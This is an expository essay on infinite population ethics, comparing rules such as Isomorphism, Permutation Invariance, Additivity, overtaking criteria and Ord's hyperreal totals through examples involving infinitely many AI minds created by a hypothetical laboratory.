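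The argument therefore depends on Zero Independence. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend it by arguing that someone who adds up welfare should care only about differences in welfare between outcomes. For finite populations, comparing two totals is the same as adding up everyone's gains and losses. If a mind would have 10 units of welfare in one outcome and 5 in another, moving the zero point of its scale up by 3 units changes the numbers to 7 and 2, but the difference is still 5.

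Isomorphism, by contrast, depends on where the zero points are. Suppose we measure each soccer player's talent from that player's own starting level. The untrained team is then all zeros and the trained team is all ones, so the teams no longer match, although only the scales have changed. This is a serious difficulty for AI minds because nobody knows where the zero point of an AI mind's welfare lies or how to line up the scales of two very different minds. A defender of Isomorphism could answer that zero marks a real boundary between lives worth living and lives not worth living, so we can't choose where to put it. Lauwers and Vallentyne think that even a real boundary would be irrelevant to a comparison based on gains and losses.

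They admit that their preference for Zero Independence over Isomorphism is controversial and "can be consistently denied". Their argument is also only for people who add up welfare. An egalitarian may think the value of a gain depends on how well off others are, and so reject Zero Independence even for two people. But expected-value reasoning about large populations usually starts by adding up welfare, and it would be odd to abandon that approach just to keep a matching.

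A drawback of rejecting Zero Independence is that the value of one mind's gain can then depend on how well off other minds are, even if they are in distant galaxies and will never interact with it. If all other minds are at 0, raising one mind from 0 to 1 is an improvement by Sum. If infinitely many other minds are at 0 and infinitely many are at 1, the same gain leaves the population exactly as good as before under Isomorphism.

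### Infinitarian paralysis

Suppose that infinitely many AI minds have a welfare of 0 and infinitely many have a welfare of 1. After we raise one mind from 0 to 1, there are still infinitely many at each level, so the new outcome matches the old one. The same is true if we raise a trillion minds to 1 or lower a trillion to 0. We could raise infinitely many without improving the outcome, as long as infinitely many remained at 0.

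Moving probability between matched futures is just as worthless. Let *v* be the value of the sparse future. Under Isomorphism, *v* is also the value of the dense future. If a laboratory's plan leads to the dense future with probability *p* and to the sparse future otherwise, its expected value is

*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *v* = *v*

whatever *p* is. Suppose the laboratory could raise *p* from 1% to 99%. Infinitely many minds would go from almost certainly having a welfare of 0 to almost certainly having a welfare of 1, and no mind would lose anything, but the expected value would stay the same. If no number can represent the value of an infinite outcome, we can reach this conclusion without one, by assuming that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them.

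This approach at least avoids a conflict, described in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024), between Statewise Dominance and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall. Anyone who accepts Isomorphism has already given up that principle.

Bostrom argues that if we apply ordinary arithmetic to infinite totals, it is always ethically indifferent what we do. He calls this conclusion "infinitarian paralysis" and thinks that no theory that implies it is acceptable, because such a theory implies that it doesn't matter whether we cause another holocaust or prevent one. Reindexing was supposed to help us compare infinite outcomes that we can't compare by their totals, but much of the paralysis returns if we use it as a test of equal value.

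Which populations reindexing shows to be equally good depends on which levels of welfare already have infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that, on two influential views in cosmology, the universe contains infinitely many near-perfect duplicates of any local physical phenomenon. If welfare comes in a limited number of levels, every level that a mind on Earth could leave or reach would then have infinitely many minds, so no change to finitely many lives would make the universe better or worse.

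If welfare varied continuously, near-perfect duplicates might all differ slightly in welfare, and changing one life could then alter the pattern. Such variation is less likely to help with AI minds. Only finitely many different lives are possible with a given finite memory and number of steps, so in an infinite population of such minds at least one life must occur infinitely often. Deliberate copying would produce many more exact duplicates.

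Some improvements survive reindexing. *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements* shows that if everyone's welfare lies between fixed limits and everyone gains at least some fixed amount, no relabeling can restore the old pattern. For example, if welfare levels span 0 to 1 and everyone gains at least 0.1, nobody is left below 0.1, though some people were before. But when infinitely many people rise from 1 to 2 and infinitely many stay at 1, relabeling can undo the gain. The essay calls this "a rather curious form of egalitarianism", since we can be sure of an improvement only if almost everyone shares in it. A laboratory that can help only some of the minds it creates could not rely on this exception.

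Most writers on infinite ethics avoid the problem by comparing each individual's welfare across the two outcomes and adding up the differences, so raising one mind from 0 to 1 counts as a gain of one. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite outcomes has this consequence, and that the only three exceptions they know of violate Pareto.

### Ninety-nine percent happy or one percent

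Ord describes a more extreme case for Isomorphism. In one infinite universe, 99% of the people on each planet are happy and 1% are miserable. In another, the percentages are reversed. Suppose every planet has 100 people. We can pair the 99 happy people on planet 1 of the mostly happy universe with the single happy people on planets 1 to 99 of the mostly miserable one, the 99 on planet 2 with those on planets 100 to 198, and so on. We can pair the miserable people in the same way, with the roles of the two universes swapped. Everyone then has a partner with the same welfare, so under Isomorphism the universes are equally good.

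Ord accepts that the matching exists but replies that it "doesn't compel us to treat them as equally valuable". One-to-one matching ignores how the members of an infinite collection are arranged. Ord also uses another measure of size, numerosity, on which a part is always smaller than the whole and there are about half as many positive even numbers as positive whole numbers. He considers neither measure more correct. His own method of adding up welfare makes the mostly happy universe better by an infinite amount.

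The online essay *Positive utility in an infinite universe* similarly suggests that "mappings lack the resolution to distinguish between different situations". The soccer team example supports this. We can match every untrained player with an equally talented trained player, but we can also match every untrained player with a more talented one, or with a less talented one. With finite teams, at most one of these matchings would be possible. Since all three are possible here, we would need some further reason to think that the matching between equals determines which team is better.

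Ord's reply shows that a matching does not prove equal value, but it is harder to show that the mostly happy universe is better. *Infinite Ethics: Infinite Problems*, another online essay, considers two universes like Ord's that contain exactly the same people, each with the same welfare in both but living in different places. The author finds it obvious that the mostly happy universe is better, and equally obvious that moving people does not by itself improve anything. These judgments conflict, so the author gives up the first and accepts that the universes are equally good.

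Pareto is consistent with the author's view, since nobody is better off in either universe. Loose Pareto supports it, because everyone has at least as much welfare in each universe as in the other. If the happy people in one universe were instead the miserable people in the other, infinitely many would gain and infinitely many would lose, and Lauwers and Vallentyne's principles would not rank the two. Lauwers and Vallentyne believe that such outcomes are incomparable when the individuals have no natural order. To conclude that the mostly happy universe is better in either version, we would have to treat how people are spread across planets as relevant to how good an outcome is.

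## Reindexing as a rule of fairness on comparisons

Under Isomorphism, relabeling an outcome never makes it better or worse. Permutation Invariance is weaker. It requires only that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after we relabel both in the same way. A population can therefore improve when infinitely many of its members gain, but it can't matter which members they are.

### Relabeling both outcomes

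Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, state the principle for a fixed, countably infinite population. Let *X* and *Y* be outcomes, let π be a permutation of the individuals, and let π(*X*) be the outcome we get by rearranging everyone's welfare in *X* according to π. Three similar principles then differ as follows:

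- **Isomorphism:** *X* and π(*X*) are equally good, for every π.
- **Finite Anonymity:** *X* and π(*X*) are equally good whenever π moves only finitely many individuals.
- **Permutation Invariance:** *X* is at least as good as *Y* exactly when π(*X*) is at least as good as π(*Y*), for every π.

The sparse and dense futures show why the third principle is consistent with Pareto when the first isn't. In the sparse future every fourth mind was happy, and in the dense future every second one was. Isomorphism implied that they were equally good because a matching turns the sparse future into the dense one. If we apply that matching to both futures, the sparse future becomes the dense one, and the dense future becomes one in which minds 3, 9, 15 and so on are happy as well as all the even-numbered minds. The second future of the pair is still better by Pareto, so relabeling has not changed the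 ranking.

Permutation Invariance does not imply Finite Anonymity. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that minds 1 and 2 have traded welfare levels of 3 and 5. If the first outcome were better, swapping the two minds in both outcomes would make the second one better, a contradiction. The outcomes must therefore be equally good or incomparable, and Permutation Invariance allows either. Finite Anonymity does not imply Permutation Invariance either, because it allows rules that add up welfare in a fixed order, starting with mind 1, and rearranging infinitely many minds can reverse such a rule's verdicts.

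Askell defends the principle as a basic requirement of fairness. Ethics can take into account that the same person is better off in one outcome than in another, but it should not matter that the person is Obama.

### Two swaps that rule out a complete ranking

Askell also proved that Pareto and Permutation Invariance together leave some outcomes unranked. Goodman and Lederman give a short version of the proof, which works for numbered AI minds. In the odd future, the odd-numbered minds have welfare 1 and the others have 0. In the even future, these values are swapped. The reduced future is the odd future with mind 1's welfare lowered to 0.

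| Mind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd future | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Even future | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Reduced future | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

Suppose the odd future is better than the even future. If we swap the welfare of minds 1 and 2, minds 3 and 4, and so on in both futures, each future becomes the other. By Permutation Invariance, the even future is then better than the odd one, which contradicts what we supposed. The same swap shows that the even future can't be better either.

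Now suppose the two are equally good. The odd future is better than the reduced one by Pareto, so the even future must also be better than the reduced one. This time, we leave mind 1 alone and swap mind 2 with mind 3, mind 4 with mind 5, and so on. This turns the even future into the reduced one and the reduced future into the even one. By Permutation Invariance, the reduced future is then better than the even one, again a contradiction.

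So the two futures are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The proof works because we can match the even-numbered minds one-to-one with all the odd-numbered ones or with all but one of them, as in Hilbert's hotel.

If we require only Finite Anonymity and Pareto, complete rankings exist, but Goodman and Lederman report that nobody can explicitly describe one, so these rankings are little help to anyone who has to make a decision.

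The proof is also a problem for expected value. If every outcome had a number as its value, we could compare any two outcomes by their numbers, so no such assignment can satisfy both Pareto and Permutation Invariance. Hyperreal numbers don't help, because any two of them can also be compared. Ord, whose theory uses hyperreals, keeps Pareto and accepts that rearranging infinitely many individuals can change an outcome's value.

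### Adding up the differences

The simplest ranking that satisfies both principles counts one outcome as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every individual. Hong and Russell point out that this ranking gives almost no guidance. Under it, for example, saving a drowning child would not make the world better if the rescuer got muddy shoes.

Additivity does better. Writing *X*ᵢ for the welfare of individual *i* in outcome *X*, it implies that *X* is better than *Y* if

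Σᵢ (*X*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ) > 0

and that they are equally good if the sum is zero. The sum must be the same in whatever order we add the differences, and it may be infinite. To check this, we can add up the gains and the losses separately. The order is irrelevant as long as at least one of the two totals is finite.

Suppose a laboratory can save either mind 1 or minds 2 to 6, and its choice doesn't affect the welfare of the infinitely many other minds.

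| | Mind 1 | Each of minds 2 to 6 | Every other mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare if the laboratory saves one | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| Welfare if it saves five | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both outcomes may have infinite totals, but the differences between them, infinitely many of which are zero, add up to 5 − 1 = 4, so saving five is better.

Pareto and Permutation Invariance alone do not imply that saving five minds is better than saving one, but they do rule out that saving one is at least as good. Suppose saving mind 1 were at least as good as saving minds 2 to 6. By Permutation Invariance, we can swap minds 1 and 2 in both outcomes, so saving mind 2 is at least as good as saving minds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. By Pareto, saving those five is better than saving only mind 1, so saving mind 2 is better than saving mind 1. But Pareto also implies that saving minds 2 to 6 is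 better than saving only mind 2, so by our supposition saving mind 1 is better than saving mind 2, which is a contradiction.

### The largest ranking

Additivity does not rank the odd and even futures, because infinitely many minds gain and infinitely many lose. Goodman and Lederman prove that no equally fair rule is more decisive when minds can have only two welfare levels. In that case, Additivity is the largest ranking that satisfies Pareto and Permutation Invariance, meaning that whenever any such ranking makes one outcome at least as good as another, so does Additivity.

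With more welfare levels, they need a third principle, Quasi-Independence. It concerns blends, in which everyone receives a weighted average of their welfare in two outcomes. For example, a mind with welfare 10 in one outcome and 4 in another has welfare 7 in an equal blend. If *X* is at least as good as *Y*, Quasi-Independence requires that *X* still be at least as good after we blend both with any third outcome in the same proportions.

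Blends involve no chance, but Goodman and Lederman justify the principle partly by appeal to gambles. They assume that two gambles are equally good if every individual has the same expected welfare in both. People who value equality may object. Suppose an egalitarian thinks that giving two minds 4 each is at least as good as giving one of them 0 and the other 10. By Permutation Invariance, the same holds if the two minds trade places. Applying Quasi-Independence twice, we can average these comparisons and conclude that 4 each is at least as good as 5 each, which contradicts Pareto. So the egalitarian must reject Quasi-Independence.

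To see what the principle adds for infinite populations, divide the minds into two infinite groups. In the first outcome, each mind in the first group has welfare 2 and each mind in the second has 0. In the second outcome, each mind in the first group has 0 and each mind in the second has 1. Goodman and Lederman use this example to show that Pareto and Permutation Invariance alone allow a ranking on which the first outcome is at least as good as the second. One might favor this ranking because, in moving from the second outcome to the first, each gain is twice as large as each loss.

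Quasi-Independence closes this gap. Suppose the first outcome is at least as good, and divide the minds into four infinite groups. We can match any one of these with the original first group, and the other three together with the original second group. Permutation Invariance therefore gives four comparisons:

| Group favored | First outcome, by group | Second outcome, by group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
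| 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Average | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾ |

If we average them, ½ for everyone is at least as good as ¾ for everyone, which contradicts Pareto. If we suppose instead that the second outcome is at least as good, we can match the original first group with three of the four groups and get a similar contradiction. The two outcomes are incomparable because an infinite group has no fixed share of the population, so we can count the minds who gain as a quarter of the total or as three quarters.

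Goodman and Lederman's main theorem generalizes this. If each outcome contains only finitely many welfare levels, Additivity is the largest ranking that satisfies Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence. The levels can be any numbers and can differ between outcomes.

The restriction matters because losses can otherwise shrink toward zero. Suppose infinitely many minds gain 1 each, while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Those losses add up to infinity, so Additivity doesn't settle the comparison. But for any positive amount, only finitely many minds lose more than that, and Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that satisfies all three principles and on which the change is an improvement. They leave open whether a largest ranking exists when outcomes can contain infinitely many levels.

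The restriction may well hold for AI minds, because if they all had the same limit on memory and running time, there would be only finitely many possible lives and welfare levels.

### Which choices Additivity ranks

Additivity does much to end infinitarian paralysis. A laboratory that can affect only finitely many minds can ignore all the others when it compares outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson think we are probably in nearly this position, since nothing travels faster than light and the universe seems to be heading toward a state that cannot support life as we know it. Additivity also ranks some choices with infinite effects. If infinitely many minds gain 1 each and a trillion lose 1,000 each, the outcome is better because the gains are infinite and the losses are finite.

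However, an infinite future of AI minds could easily involve both infinite gains and infinite losses. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention that a later civilization might carry out infinitely many computations and simulate infinitely many minds. That civilization's values might depend on choices people make now. In one of their examples, a society that gives more weight to individuals with greater cognitive capacities produces welfare levels of 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on, while another produces 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on.

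Which society looks better on average depends on the order in which we list the minds. If we alternate between the two kinds, the first society averages 4 and the second 3.5. If we list three less capable minds for every more capable one, the first averages 3 and the second 3.25. Both orders include every mind exactly once. By Goodman and Lederman's theorem, anyone who wants to rank these societies must give up one of the three principles.

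### Accepting incomparability

Askell reaches many verdicts of incomparability without Quasi-Independence. In one of her examples, the same people exist in two worlds and belong to three infinite groups. Their welfare is 1, 3 and 7 in the first world and 7, 4 and 1 in the second. She splits the first group into two infinite halves, then exchanges the second half with the third group in both worlds:

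| World | First half of group A | Second half of group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| First, rearranged | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Second, rearranged | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Suppose the first world is at least as good as the second. Then the rearranged first world is at least as good as the rearranged second. But by Pareto, the second world is better than the rearranged first, and the rearranged second is better than the first. So the second world is better than the first, which contradicts the supposition. A similar rearrangement shows that the second world is not at least as good as the first.

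Askell's rearrangements move people into each other's whole situations, including their places in space and time. The rearranged worlds therefore have the same density of happy people as the originals. Ranking worlds by that density would order the rearranged worlds the same way as the originals, so the contradiction would return.

She concludes that almost all pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable. Accepting this may be the least bad option, but she also thinks it becomes more plausible on reflection. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many have 0, and everyone at one level moves to the other. Each level still has infinitely many people, but these equal numbers give us no reason to call the old and new worlds equally good. The sparse and dense futures also have infinitely many people at each level, yet Pareto makes the dense one better. It isn't clear what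 other reason we could have for calling the old and new worlds equally good.

### What we may do

Incomparability is harder to accept when we have to act. Askell considers an agent who can cure fifty sick people or leave them sick. In a version with AI minds, a laboratory is 90% sure that its choice affects only fifty minds, but sees a 10% chance that it also affects three infinite groups of other minds. The last two options below are the same as the first two, but with groups 1 and 3 swapped.

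| Option | The fifty | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave sick | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cure, groups traded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave sick, groups traded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the laboratory must cure the fifty minds when its only alternative is to leave them sick. If it doesn't matter who is in which group, it must also cure them when the groups have traded places. Askell adds a principle called No Infinite Risks, which forbids an option that might make infinitely many individuals worse off than the alternative would and has no chance of making infinitely many better off.

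By this principle, the laboratory must choose "leave sick" over "cure, groups traded", because group 2 does better under "leave sick" and groups 1 and 3 do equally well under both. For the same reason, it must choose "leave sick, groups traded" over "cure". The required choices form a circle, in which the laboratory must reject each option in favor of another. We get a similar circle if we start by supposing that the laboratory must leave the minds sick.

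To avoid the circle, we would have to say that curing and not curing are both permissible or both impermissible. The same argument applies to the choice of whether to torture fifty happy minds. It does not assume that only consequences matter, so it is also a problem for duty-based theories, unless they reject No Infinite Risks. Askell describes the result as "a kind of moral nihilism that most of us would consider reprehensible".

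This result is a strong reason to reconsider the principles that led to it. A small chance of infinite effects is enough for the argument to apply, even with a 90% chance that only fifty minds are involved.

### Giving up a principle instead

One could deny that "at least as good as" is transitive. Transitivity is the principle that if *X* is at least as good as *Y* and *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*. Askell thinks it is one of the principles we are least likely to deny. Denying it would also leave expected-value reasoning without a ranking to use.

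Another objection is that some rearrangements are impossible. Perhaps a human could not have had a hamster's life, and a small AI model could not have had the life of a much larger one. Askell replies that two lives need to match only in ethically relevant respects. Even if we restricted rearrangements, much incomparability would remain, particularly among AI minds that are copies of one program.

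A third option is to reject Pareto. Askell discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person consists only of connected physical and mental events. If Parfit is right, we might care about the quality of experiences, not whose they are. But we would still have to compare infinitely many good experiences with infinitely many bad ones. If we adopted a version of Pareto for experiences, even fewer worlds would be comparable, because it would require that no single experience be worse.

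Giving up Permutation Invariance helps expected-value reasoning the most. Hong and Russell describe social discounting, which multiplies each individual's welfare by a weight, using weights that have a finite sum. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, every outcome then has a finite value, every gamble has a finite expected value, and Pareto still holds.

But the weights have to shrink toward zero. Suppose they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Raising mind 1 from 0 to 1 adds 1/2, but raising every mind from mind 3 onward by the same amount adds only 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. Under these weights, a laboratory would do more good by helping mind 1 than by helping infinitely many others. Hong and Russell call such discounting "wildly unfair", which seems right.

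A less drastic way to give up Permutation Invariance is to give everyone the same weight and add up their welfare in a fixed order. We would then need a reason to prefer one order to another. The obvious options are to order individuals by when or where they live, but Askell sees no reason to think that times and places matter ethically.

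## Adding up welfare in a chosen order

Reindexing can also mean putting infinitely many individuals in a particular order and adding up their welfare one at a time. This method ranks many outcomes that Additivity leaves unranked, and one version gives each outcome a number that we can multiply by a probability. But a different order can give a different answer.

### Running totals

Economists developed the method to compare policies whose effects never end. Under the overtaking criterion, one outcome is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. In symbols, *X* is better than *Y* if there is some point *T* such that, for every *t* after *T*,

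*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₜ > *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₜ

Tarsney and Wilkinson's two societies, which Additivity could not rank, show how this works. One had welfare levels of 2, 6, 2, 6, and the other had levels of 3, 4, 3, 4.

| Minds counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, first society | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 24 |
| Running total, second society | 3 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 21 |

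The first society leads from the fourth mind onward, so it is better by the overtaking criterion.

Neither the odd future nor the even future overtakes the other. The running total begins 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 for the odd future and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 for the even future, so the odd future repeatedly moves one ahead before the even future draws level. Lauwers and Vallentyne discuss a related rule, the catching-up criterion, which requires only that an outcome not keep falling behind. This rule ranks the odd future higher, but only because the list starts with mind 1. If we list mind 2 before mind 1, mind 4 before mind 3, and so on, the even future ranks higher.

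### How the order decides

Lauwers and Vallentyne give an example in which the order matters even more. They compare a population in which everybody has a welfare of 0 with one in which infinitely many minds have 1 and infinitely many have −1.

| Minds counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, first order | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
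| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Welfare, second order | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Running total | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3 |

In the first order, the running total is always above zero, so the population is better than the population of zeros, but in the second it is always below zero, so the population is worse. Both lists contain the same minds with the same welfare. The second has two unhappy minds for every happy one, which is possible because there are infinitely many of each.

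Calling an outcome better whenever at least one order puts it ahead would make this population both better and worse than the zeros. Lauwers and Vallentyne instead require an outcome to stay ahead in every order. They prove that this produces the same ranking as Additivity, so we lose the extra comparisons that made running totals attractive.

The order can matter even when the running total settles on a finite number, as in the earlier bet whose results contributed 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. This series has a finite sum only because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. In *A Puzzle about Sums*, Lee explains Bernhard Riemann's theorem that we can rearrange the terms of any such series to reach any number. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the total passes 100, add negative terms until it drops below, and repeat. We eventually use every term, and the total settles on 100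 because the terms shrink toward zero.

Lee discusses a scale loaded with infinitely many iron balls and balloons whose weights follow this series. If two people typed the weights into calculators in different orders and got different totals, it would be absurd to conclude that the collection had two weights. Lee proposes adding up the weight within larger and larger regions of space, so that the objects' locations determine the order. Adding up welfare also requires an order that comes from the minds themselves or their surroundings.

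### Ord's infinite totals

Overtaking ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Ord measures this difference with hyperreal numbers, which include infinities of many sizes.

We begin by writing down the running totals. If every mind has a welfare of 1, they are 1, 2, 3, …, and if every mind has 2, they are 2, 4, 6, …. Ord then treats each whole sequence as a single number. He calls the first one ω. Since we do arithmetic on these numbers place by place, the second is 2ω:

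1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω

2 + 2 + 2 + … = 2ω

We also need a rule for when one sequence is larger than another, since each may be ahead at infinitely many places. Ord uses a free ultrafilter, which is a way of designating some sets of places as "large". One number is larger than another if its sequence is ahead at a large set of places, and the two are equal if their sequences agree at a large set. The designations must follow these rules:

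- Any set that leaves out only finitely many places is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The places that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- For every set of places, either that set or the set of all the other places is large, but not both.

These totals behave much like finite ones. Lowering one mind's welfare from 1 to 0 reduces the total from ω to ω − 1. Saving five minds instead of one makes the total 4 higher. A one-in-a-million chance of ω is worth ω/1,000,000, so it is no longer as good as a certainty of ω.

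They also settle Bostrom's choice between getting the middle of his three worlds for certain and gambling on the best and worst ones. The best world beats the middle one by five units of welfare in every three places, for a total of about 5ω/3. But welfare keeps rising in the middle world and stays at 1 for everyone in the worst, so the middle world beats the worst by about ω²/2, which is infinitely more than 5ω/3. The certain option is therefore better unless the chance of the best world is one or infinitesimally close to it.

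### Rankings that nobody can write down

For some populations, the choice of ultrafilter determines whether the total is infinitely good or infinitely bad, even when the order is fixed. Suppose successive minds have welfare levels of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, so the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Ord calculates that the total is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd-numbered places form a large set, and −ω/2 if the even-numbered places do.

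Ord responds by accepting a claim as definitely true only if it holds on every ultrafilter. Making one of these minds 7 units happier then definitely adds 7 to the total, but whether the total is positive is indeterminate. This cautious version ranks outcomes exactly as the overtaking criterion does, and Ord concedes that overtaking is simpler for anyone who only wants a ranking.

Choosing one ultrafilter would let us rank every pair of outcomes. But the proof that free ultrafilters exist uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain selections exist without providing a way to make them. No finite description specifies a particular free ultrafilter.

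A cleverer method would not solve this, because nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies both Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Ord credits this result to the economists Zame, Lauwers and Dubey. Wilkinson notes in *Infinite aggregation* (2020) that Lauwers proved it even for populations in which welfare is always 0 or 1, so the problem would remain if every AI mind were simply happy or neutral. Wilkinson therefore gives up completeness and asks only that a ranking cover the choices people actually face.

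### Moving every guest up one room

Suppose the guest in each room *n* of Hilbert's hotel has a welfare of *n*, and the manager moves everyone up one room without admitting anybody new. Counting the empty room as zero, we get:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare before the move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
| Welfare after the move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
| Change in running total | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | … |

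The last row is −ω, so the move lowers the total by an infinite amount, although every guest is exactly as happy as before.

Ord, who discusses the same lists as periods of time, replies that any theory that satisfies Pareto must say this. The list 0, 1, 2, 3, … would also result if everyone stayed put and lost one unit, and by Pareto that loss is a change for the worse. He says there isn't enough structure to treat the cases differently. He is right if we have only the two lists. But if we also know who is in each room, we can see that nobody loses anything when the guests move, whereas everybody loses a unit in the case where they stay put. Pareto for guests does not require us to call the move bad, though Pareto for rooms does.

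Adding newcomers creates the opposite problem. If every guest has a welfare of 1 and a newcomer with the same welfare takes the empty room, the list is 1, 1, 1, … before and after, and the total is still ω. The total would stay at ω even if infinitely many such newcomers took the odd-numbered rooms. Summing welfare by room therefore counts these extra happy lives as no improvement.

If a laboratory plans an endless list of AI minds, each with welfare 1, the total is ω. If it then cancels every second mind, the new total depends on how the list treats the canceled minds. If they keep their places as zeros, the total falls to about ω/2. If the remaining minds are renumbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total is still ω. Before using these sums, we have to decide whether a mind that never exists still has a place in the order.

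### Dyson's future and the doubling system

In Ord's version of Dyson's endless future, active periods of equal length alternate with exponentially longer periods of hibernation. He suggests that its total value may be about the natural logarithm of ω. In Dyson's own worked example, total experience grows as the fourth root of time, so the same method gives a total value proportional to the fourth root of ω.

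Both values are infinite but far below ω. A future with one unit of welfare a year would accumulate a trillion units in its first trillion years, while one whose total welfare grows as the logarithm of time would accumulate about 28. Any fixed chance of ω, however small, is worth more than a guarantee of log ω. So by expected value, a society that could be sure of Dyson's future should give it up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of constant flourishing.

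The order also matters for gambles. If we add up the doubling system's expected value one coin flip at a time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. Ord instead adds up the contributions by size of outcome:

| Number of minds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to expected value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | … |

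The contributions are the same, but they are now spread out among more and more zeros, so the sum is about log₂ ω. The choice of arrangement affects decisions. On the first arrangement, the doubling system is a thousand times better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of infinitely many happy minds worth ω, but on the second it is infinitely worse.

Adding by size also gives an awkward result if the system creates twice as many minds in every outcome. Its expected value should double, but the sum comes to two less than double. Ord acknowledges that his method has trouble with such cases. He suggests arranging the states from worst to best and adding over their probabilities, but he has not yet fully worked out this approach.

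### Regions of space and time

Ord says he cannot see how to apply his method to a set of people with no order, so he applies it to welfare spread through space. He picks a starting point, adds up the welfare within a sphere around it, and lets the sphere grow.

The starting point can change the total. Suppose Hamkins and Montero's soccer players stand in a line, with player *k* at position *k* and a talent of *k*. If we expand outward from player 0, each player on the right cancels one on the left, and the total stays at zero. If we start from player 1, the totals are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. If we start from player −1, they are −1, −3, −5, −7 and so on. The team's total talent is therefore zero, positive infinity or negative infinity, depending on where we start. Ord counts the need for an origin as a limitation, since most people think that physical space has no special center.

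He also has trouble combining infinite space with infinite time. A future with ω units of welfare at every moment should total ω². But a future with 1, 3, 5, 7, … units at successive moments also totals ω², even though it is worse at every moment.

Wilkinson avoids choosing a center by considering all of them. Regions expand from each center through space and time, and one outcome is better than another if, from every center, its total welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The trained soccer team passes this test because every position improves by one.

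In one of Wilkinson's examples, you must let either every second or every fifth person in an infinite line be killed. If people are the locations of value, Pareto and Permutation Invariance make the two outcomes incomparable. Under the expanding-regions rule, letting every fifth person be killed is better, because any large enough stretch of the line then contains more survivors. To get this result, Wilkinson treats positions in space and time as the locations of value. Bostrom objects that this departs from the utilitarian idea that where people live does not fundamentally matter.

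The simple version of the rule also fails to rank the options in many ordinary cases. In another of Wilkinson's examples, a woman can save some number of lives, but her choice also has endless random effects on later events, such as which children people conceive. If these effects are independent and equally likely to be good or bad, the difference between the running totals is a random walk. With probability one, it keeps returning to zero however many lives she could save, so neither total stays larger. A laboratory whose decisions affect which minds others create later could be in the same position. Wilkinson proposes a stronger rule for such cases.

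### Cain's sphere of suffering

*Infinite Utility* (Cain 1995) presents the hardest cases for this approach. Cain imagines infinitely many immortal people, each at a fixed place in an infinite universe. A sphere one foot across appears, and its diameter grows by a foot every year. In one version, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. The other version reverses this.

In the first version, the sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers forever. In the second, each person suffers for at most a finite time and is then happy forever. Adding up welfare person by person therefore favors the second version. But at every moment the sphere contains finitely many people and infinitely many are outside it, so adding up welfare moment by moment favors the first, even though everyone in it ends up suffering forever.

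If we expand through space and time together, the result depends on how much distance we treat as equal to a year. Suppose people are evenly spread and we look at regions centered on the place and time where the sphere appears. If a year counts as one foot, about 4% of the life in each region after that time is inside the sphere. If a year counts as one inch, the figure is about 79%. The rule therefore favors eternal suffering on the first scale and eternal happiness on the second. Wilkinson acknowledges that there are many ways to combine time and space into a single distance, and the choice doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

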